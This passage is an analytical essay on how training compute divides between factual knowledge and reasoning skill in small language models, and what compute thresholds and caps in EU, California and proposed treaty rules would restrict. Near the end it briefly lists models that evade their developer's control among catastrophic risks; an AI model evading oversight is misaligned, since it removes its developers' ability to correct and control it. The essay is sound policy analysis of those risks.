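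Models did best on knowledge questions with more parameters than is usually best for general text, and best on code with fewer parameters and more training text. This pattern appeared in all the datasets and was clearest at the smaller compute budgets.

The training text could have caused this, since about 58% of it came from documents rich in facts and only 20% from documents containing code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied both shares at the smallest compute budget. For both skills, the best network size grew as the share of relevant text grew. But at equal shares, the best size was still larger for knowledge than for code on average. The best sizes matched only when the text contained about 2.1 times as much code as fact-rich material.

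Roberts and colleagues suspect that facts are harder to compress. They also found that tests covering many programming languages favoured larger networks than tests of Python alone. Code in a rare language may therefore need extra capacity, as rare skills did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

All the models they compared at one budget took the same amount of compute to train, so a skill that does best in a network half the size also needs twice the text. Although they call code "data-hungry", it therefore doesn't necessarily need little compute. The experiment measures how best to divide a budget between network size and text. It doesn't show whether knowledge or code declines more when the budget shrinks.

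They also found that, at the smallest compute budget, adding code to the training text improved predictions of code more than moving up to the next budget would have. Predictions on knowledge questions got worse as the share of code rose. A developer short of compute could therefore protect a chosen skill by changing the training text, but would give up some factual knowledge.

The evidence comes from small training runs, and even the largest compute budget is less than a tenth of the 7.5 × 10²² FLOP in the European Commission's example of a small model. Code also stands in for reasoning in general, and the models had no reinforcement learning. The best split may matter less in large runs. When Roberts and colleagues used different collections of text to choose the best network size, the sizes differed by more than 30% at the smallest budget but by only a little over 10% at the three largest.

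### The compute behind a strong small model

Sina Weibo has not published the compute used to train VibeThinker-3B. The technical report, *VibeThinker-3B*, gives no figure for pretraining, which Alibaba carried out. According to *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, the report also omits the total chip time for the later stages.

Other small models give a rough estimate of the pretraining compute. The Commission's example was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, according to tw93.fun's *LLM Training Demystified* (2026). Training a model with 3 billion parameters on that much text would take between 6 × 10²² and 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Even 25 trillion tokens would take only 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025.

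Meta used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is little compute by the standards of the largest models but a lot for a model of this size. The same guide puts the most efficient amount of text for an 8-billion-parameter model at around 200 billion tokens, and Meta used 75 times as much. The 200 billion figure comes from the "Chinchilla" study, which looked for the best model that a fixed amount of compute could produce. At the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters, the same compute would have trained a 69-billion-parameter model. Developers accept this inefficiency because a small model is cheaper to run.

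Good small models therefore take much more compute to train than their size suggests. Pretraining a strong 3-billion-parameter model may take about as much compute as filling a slightly larger network with facts. With 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a developer could instead train a dense 4.2-billion-parameter network to memorise about 150 million biographies, showing it each one 1,000 times.

MAI-Thinking-1 is a useful comparison for VibeThinker-3B because Microsoft AI trained it without any output from other companies' models, while VibeThinker-3B learned from stronger models. The two scored almost the same on AIME 2026 (94.5% and 94.3%), but MAI-Thinking-1's base model took at least 26 times as much compute to train, assuming VibeThinker-3B's base model was trained on no more than 15 trillion tokens. That estimate leaves out the compute used to train the stronger models VibeThinker-3B learned from. AIME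 is also too easy to separate strong models, and MAI-Thinking-1 can do much more than competition mathematics.

Pretraining has become more efficient too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that better text had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods by a factor of 3.7. They used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, so the gains may differ for large models or harder reasoning.

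### What reinforcement learning takes

Reinforcement learning uses more arithmetic per token than pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per active parameter to generate each token of an attempt and six more to learn from it. To keep training from changing the model too much, many developers also compare the attempt with the output of an earlier copy, which takes another two. The total is eight or ten operations, compared with six in pretraining.

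Reinforcement learning on a trillion tokens of attempts generated by a 3-billion-parameter model would take 2.4 to 3 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of the compute needed to pretrain it on 15 trillion tokens. A trillion tokens would be enough for more than 15 million attempts of about 64,000 tokens each, the maximum length that VibeThinker-3B's developers allowed.

Long attempts take a lot of compute. With their earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model, VibeThinker-3B's developers reduced this by starting with a short limit on their length and gradually raising it. When they tried this with the larger model, it learned to cut its reasoning short and never fully recovered, so they used the long limit from the start.

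In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail grade contains at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was, whereas in pretraining the model can learn something from every token. Reinforcement learning therefore takes a lot of compute to teach facts, even if it works well for skills the model already partly has.

The problem gets worse for agents. Cursor, which makes a programming tool of the same name, trains its models on attempts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and Cursor explains in its research announcement for the model that a final grade gives little indication of which step went wrong. Its developers therefore insert a short hint, such as a list of the tools the model can use, where the model made a mistake. They then train the model, without the hint, toward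 the probabilities it gave with the hint. This gets more information out of each attempt.

Until recently, reinforcement learning used very little of the total training compute. In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI law. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that pretraining cost about $200 million and all of post-training cost about $2 million.

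OpenAI's o1 and similar models changed this in late 2024. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that its reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. With that training and longer reasoning before each answer, accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

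For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps.

In the same 2025 article, Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pretraining grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would have gone from a tenth of pretraining compute to matching it in four to seven months. Its growth would then have had to slow, because no developer can increase its total compute tenfold every few months.

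Reinforcement learning can also replace some pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods would let a developer match GPT-4.5's overall performance with $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million, and the same $2 million of post-training. The cheaper model would reason as well as the more expensive one but would probably know fewer obscure facts, since reinforcement learning adds so few of them.

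### Is skill becoming the larger cost?

In at least one recent model, most of the compute went into training after the original pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the open model Kimi K2.5 and reports that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Cursor doesn't give a separate figure for reinforcement learning, and some of the additional training was continued pretraining on code, which teaches knowledge of programming as well as skill.

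*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model from October 2026 and lists about 53,200 hours of chip time for adapting it from an existing model. Continued pretraining took about two-thirds of that time, and training on example answers took about a third. Reinforcement learning took 763 hours, or 1.4%, and the released version had only 40 steps of it. The list leaves out tests and discarded runs, so the total time spent on reinforcement learning was probably higher.

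Measuring by chip time also overstates reinforcement learning's share of FLOP, because chips are idle for much of the time while the model generates attempts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. The same number of operations therefore takes roughly two to three times as long in reinforcement learning, which could become a developer's largest expense before it accounts for most of the operations.

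Finding a method that works can cost far more than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024, and 23% and 12% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over later periods. The rest went to experiments, training data written by models, and models the companies never released. These figures cover facts and skills together, so they don't show which of the two needs more experiments.

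People who follow the industry expect reinforcement learning's share of training compute to keep growing. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute major recent gains in ability to greater use of it. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compares the resources needed for leading post-training with those needed for pretraining at the start of 2023, and warns that fewer and fewer groups can afford such post-training. But Epoch AI cautions that there is little data on how the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with compute, and thinks the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1.

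More skill hasn't always required more total training compute, either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The largest training runs had probably already passed that level in 2025.

Skills therefore probably take more compute than facts in models built mainly for programming and similar work. For general models this is unclear, because the leading developers seldom publish how they divide their compute. Some of the pretraining compute that teaches a model facts also prepares it to learn skills. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the better a model predicted text after continued pretraining, the better it performed after reinforcement learning. A developer who cuts pretraining too far would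 therefore lose some skill as well as some knowledge.

Reinforcement learning also improves a model more slowly as training continues. Microsoft AI describes the improvement of MAI-Thinking-1 over thousands of steps as log-linear, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. If that pattern holds more widely, a model given a tenth as much reinforcement learning would lose the last few points of skill but keep most of the earlier gains.

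## What would a limit on training compute restrict?

Laws in the EU and California each set a training-compute threshold above which a model's developer takes on extra duties, but neither law forbids a training run. A compute cap would forbid runs above a certain size, but the best-known caps are still proposals. A threshold works if it picks out most of the models that deserve a closer look. Whether dangerous abilities need a lot of compute matters much more for a cap, because a cap has to hold back those abilities directly.

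### Thresholds that trigger duties

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or images. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, because a model trained with that much compute presumably matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer of a model above this threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

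A developer can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, according to the copy of its guidelines at PPC Land.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models before release, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI but left the duties for large models on schedule, according to the National Law Review. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had called the compute threshold outdated and asked the EU to raise it, Euronews (2025) reported.

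California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, sets a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in a 2023 US executive order that has since been withdrawn. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The legislature said it aimed for more transparency about models that could contribute to a catastrophe. It also found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need more legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

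### Caps that would forbid larger runs

In the March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed that no AI output should depend on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total and that no system should run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The essay's chapter *How to not build AGI* calls compute a very imperfect proxy for ability and risk, but one that outsiders can measure and verify. The 10²⁷ limit was higher than the compute used for any model at the time, and Aguirre expected to adjust it as people learned more about how ability grows with compute.

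Aguirre intends his cap to prevent runaway superintelligence. He doesn't expect it to stop AI that could cause serious disruption unless it is set quite low. To control such AI, he relies on strict legal liability and licensing, with the toughest rules for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

The limit on running speed would hardly affect small models. It equals the combined top speed of about 100,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 billion operations to write one token, so it could write about 17 billion tokens a second without breaking the limit.

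A much lower cap appears in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published the full text that November. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which has three limits:

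- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This is slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues expect models of this size to be safe with the methods of that time, and they wanted some margin for better methods.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from inspectors, who check the code and allow only methods on an approved list. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless. Reaching that figure takes 16 H100s about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to pass it by accident.
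- Further training of models that already exist may use at most 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the parameters of many were public. The agreement can't stop people from using those models, but it could stop them from making large changes.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They chose to limit training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also allow exceptions, such as those for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

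### What fits under each figure

The table shows some models that took less training compute than each figure. The estimates for the two DeepSeek models and gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, are the ones Scher and colleagues use.

| FLOP | Purpose of the figure | Models that took less |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU, general-purpose model | The Commission's example of a small model (7.5 × 10²²) |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's cap | Llama 3 8B (7.2 × 10²³), probably VibeThinker-3B (under 5 × 10²³) |
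| 10²⁵ | EU, systemic risk | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴), gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴) |
| 10²⁶ | California | Llama 3.1 405B (4 × 10²⁵), most Claude models released in 2026 |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre's cap | Every model trained by March 2025 |

If Anthropic's account of its own training is right, most of its 2026 models fall below California's figure, although they are among the most capable in the world. Aguirre's cap may only now be starting to matter. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and if they keep growing about fourfold a year, as they have historically, they will take about 20 months to grow another tenfold.

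MIRI's cap is the best test of the idea that compute limits knowledge more than skill, because there are capable models both above and below it. Gpt-oss-120B took at least ten times as much compute as VibeThinker-3B. The paper *VibeThinker-3B* lists almost equal scores for the two models on olympiad-level mathematics (75.6 and 76.4), but the larger model leads by 10 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. This is roughly what the idea predicts, though GPQA Diamond tests reasoning as well as knowledge.

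Agents-A1 is probably under MIRI's cap too. Its developers started from a model with 3 billion active parameters, and training a model that size would take about 56 trillion tokens of text to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times as much as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. If Agents-A1 is under the cap, then a limit that its supporters deliberately set low still allows an agent that can search the web about as well as some trillion-parameter models and work on a machine-learning problem for 12 hours. But they set the cap for the methods of mid-2025, and both small models came out a year later. Scher and colleagues warned that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might become much more capable by the time an agreement took effect.

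The same cap would restrict knowledge less than it might seem. With 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model with 11 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. If the model were dense, Li's line for factual recall predicts a score of 41%. A mixture-of-experts model with the same ratio of total to active parameters as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B would have about 260 billion parameters in total and a predicted score of 63%, compared with 72% for a model with a trillion parameters. The 260-billion-parameter model would still lack many rare facts, perhaps three-quarters of those the trillion-parameter model knows if capacity per parameter stays the same.

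### What the small models took from larger ones

The strongest objection to this argument is that VibeThinker-3B and Agents-A1 learned from more capable models, whose training may have taken far more compute. If so, they show what a small model can do when it learns from one trained with far more compute.

VibeThinker-3B imitated worked solutions from "strong teacher models" that its developers don't name. The developers also wrote many new problems with no known answer, had teachers solve each one several times, and treated the most common answer as correct. After this first stage, the model learned mainly from its own attempts.

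Agents-A1 depended on other models for more than the internet searches it imitated. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* reports that a strong model supplied solutions to science problems, with and without tools. During reinforcement learning on search tasks, another language model judged whether the answers were correct. Only its specialised teachers, which were versions of the same model, were no larger than the agent.

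Learning by imitation took very little compute. The model trained once on its 100,000 records, which averaged 45,000 tokens each. By the 6ND formula, with 3 billion active parameters, this used about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of MIRI's limit on further training. The figure is rough, and the later stages added more, but it shows that a small model can acquire skills with little compute once somebody has good examples of them.

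Epoch AI argues that the usual way of counting compute hides a student model's dependence on its teacher. Training a student to match a teacher's probabilities requires compute to train the teacher, run it to produce the probabilities, and train the student. Policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a larger one called Behemoth.

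Many counts of training compute leave out the compute used to generate training text with other models. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating this text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute, and much of the text came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Many counts also leave out the compute used to train and run *reward models*, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

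Some rules count some of the compute used outside a model's own training run. The AI Act includes compute used to generate training text. For a distilled model, the Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Aguirre's proposal, in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, similarly counts the training of any larger model that supplied a distilled model's training data. If one of VibeThinker-3B's teachers had taken as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, this method would put the student's total above 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least six times its own compute.

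The teacher's training compute belongs in the total if the question is how much compute it took to create a small reasoning model from scratch. But once trained, a teacher can help train any number of students, so the compute needed for the next student is much closer to that of the student's own training.

### Small models without a stronger teacher

A model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating another model's solutions, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did. MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason without any output from other companies' models. But both are large. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, and pretraining MAI-Thinking-1's base took about seven times as much compute as MIRI's cap allows.

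It is much less clear how far a model with 3 billion parameters could get this way. A model learns little from problems it never solves, and a small model that had never seen a teacher's solutions would probably fail at more of the hard ones. It might still improve by starting with easier problems, but it could need much more compute or stop improving at a lower level.

There are reasons to expect some success. Syed's edits suggest that small networks can have more mathematical ability than they show, and Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that small networks can learn rare skills from enough examples. Programs can check answers in mathematics and programming without a large model. Practising research or customer service is harder without a strong model, because somebody has to write realistic tasks, play the other people involved and judge the results. AgenticQwen relied on a larger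 model for all three.

### A cap before or after the large models

The effect of a cap therefore depends on when it starts. If governments had banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP before anyone trained a larger model, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B would not exist, and every teacher model would also have to fit under the cap. Developers could still use reinforcement learning and train new models on the best work of earlier ones, but they would have fewer good solutions to train on and weaker models to grade open-ended work. The cap would probably hold back reasoning and agency as well as knowledge, at least for some years.

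How long a cap would delay a given level of ability depends on how quickly training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to match DeepSeek-V3 after one year and a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP after a little over four. The estimate comes from a period when developers could train large models freely, and some of the improvement in training text came from those models, so progress would probably be slower under a cap. It would be unlikely to stop, because researchers can test many ideas in small training runs.

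A cap introduced now would work differently, since many strong models already exist and anyone can download some of them. Developers could keep using these models to generate examples for training small ones, even if nobody trained a larger model again. MIRI's limit on further training would prevent major changes to the existing models, but people could still use them, since that requires no training. Scher and colleagues accept that once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control how people run it. They expect such controls to be more intrusive than limits on training, which is one of their main reasons for wanting to stop early.

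Existing large models might also limit how capable small agents trained with their help can become. AgenticQwen improved more slowly as it approached the score of the larger model that wrote and graded its tasks. If that is typical, small agents might come close to today's large models in open-ended work but have trouble passing them. A small model has a better chance of passing the larger model that helps train it in mathematics and programming, where a program can judge the result.

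The cap would therefore restrict mainly knowledge only if good teachers already exist. Even then, the evidence is strongest for skills that developers can train and check on a large scale. The small agents are still noticeably worse at machine-learning engineering, and a cap might hold back that work for longer.

### A first filter or a firm limit

The case for compute thresholds requires only a rough relationship between compute and ability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call compute an imperfect proxy for risk but the best available first filter. More compute tends to produce more capable models, which people can misuse in more ways and are likely to rely on more heavily, so failures matter more. Regulators can also estimate compute before training begins, and the companies that supply the chips can help verify it. Tests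 of a finished model are more informative but come later and take more work.

Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute to decide which models to examine, and to base most safety requirements on the results. They accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and expect other laws to deal with some of these. The small reasoning models are consistent with this position, because a compute threshold can miss some dangerous models and still catch many others. But if small agents keep improving, the threshold will miss more dangerous models.

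Their recommendation that regulators count only pretraining is now outdated. They made it partly because later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14%. Later training has since taken a larger share of compute in models such as R1-Zero and Composer 2.5, and the EU and California count it too.

Even when a rule counts the compute used for further training, that amount doesn't show how much the training changes the model. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The imitation stage of Agents-A1 probably used less than a thousandth of its base model's training compute, yet it made the model much better at searching.

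Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, is more sceptical of compute thresholds. In a 2024 paper that Heim and Koessler discuss, she questions whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. Recent models support her warning. SmolLM3 and VibeThinker-3B are the same size but differ greatly in mathematical ability, and the difference in their pretraining compute is unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch AI adds that tools such as web search and a programming environment can make a model far more capable after training. It suggests combining compute with tests of ability, or regulating particular uses of AI or whole companies instead of single models.

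Heim and Koessler reply that methods improve gradually, so regulators have time to update the threshold. They note that better methods are a reason to lower it, because a model needs less compute to become dangerous. But regulators might raise it if they learn that models of a given size are safe, or if cheaper training brings many small companies under rules meant for large ones.

Most supporters of caps expect to lower them. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could reduce the cap to compensate for better methods, or raise it if developers could prove that larger models were safe. Aguirre concedes that compute might eventually become nearly irrelevant, and governments would then have to regulate abilities directly. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but a change would lapse after 30 days without approval from the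 United States and China. Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into more efficient training, because otherwise the cap would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary computers.

If recall continues to lag, repeatedly lowering a cap to match improvements in reasoning would produce models that reason about as well as before but recall fewer and fewer facts. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, keeping reasoning ability constant for five years would mean cutting the cap 243-fold, from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. But recall at a given model size has barely improved since 2023. If that continued, a dense model could store only about a sixteenth as many facts after the cut, since the number of facts grows with the square root of compute. The loss could be greater in a mixture-of-experts model.

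Aguirre's exemptions are worth reconsidering for the same reason. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a model used at most a tenth of the capped amount of compute. Agents-A1 probably used less than a thousandth of that amount, even though it is best at acting on its own over many steps. Aguirre's licensing rules would still cover a small agent if it were autonomous, general and intelligent enough.

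### Does knowing less make a model safer?

Even if a cap reduced only knowledge, it might prevent some harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks with no meaningful human involvement, and models that evade their developer's control. Expert help in a specialised field depends partly on rare facts, which small models lose first. Cyberattacks and evading control probably depend more on programming and carrying out long plans.

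Aguirre's three warning signs don't include how much a model knows, but he makes an exception for fields like virology. He writes that an expert AI system in that field should probably face stricter rules even if it can do nothing else and cannot act on its own.

But a cap is a crude way to keep such expertise out of a model. It limits how much a model can know in total and has no effect on which subjects it knows. Even a small network can hold a lot of specialist material if its developers train it on that. A general model trained under the cap would miss rare facts from every field, including ones that doctors and safety researchers need.

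Retrieval can supply some of the knowledge a capped model lacks. Gu and colleagues' experiments showed that it works best when a model already has the right documents, and less well when the model must choose its own path through many pages. Expert work often involves choosing such a path. An expert knows which sources to trust, what usually goes wrong and which details a written account leaves out. A model with little specialist knowledge might find individual facts easily and still fail to notice that something important was missing. Some of this expert judgment may never have been written down, and search can't supply that part.

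Moving facts from a model's parameters to outside documents also changes who can control access to those facts. The operator of a search service or scientific database can refuse a request or investigate a suspicious one. By contrast, once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can reliably withdraw the facts stored in them. The operator's control offers little protection, however, when the documents are freely available.
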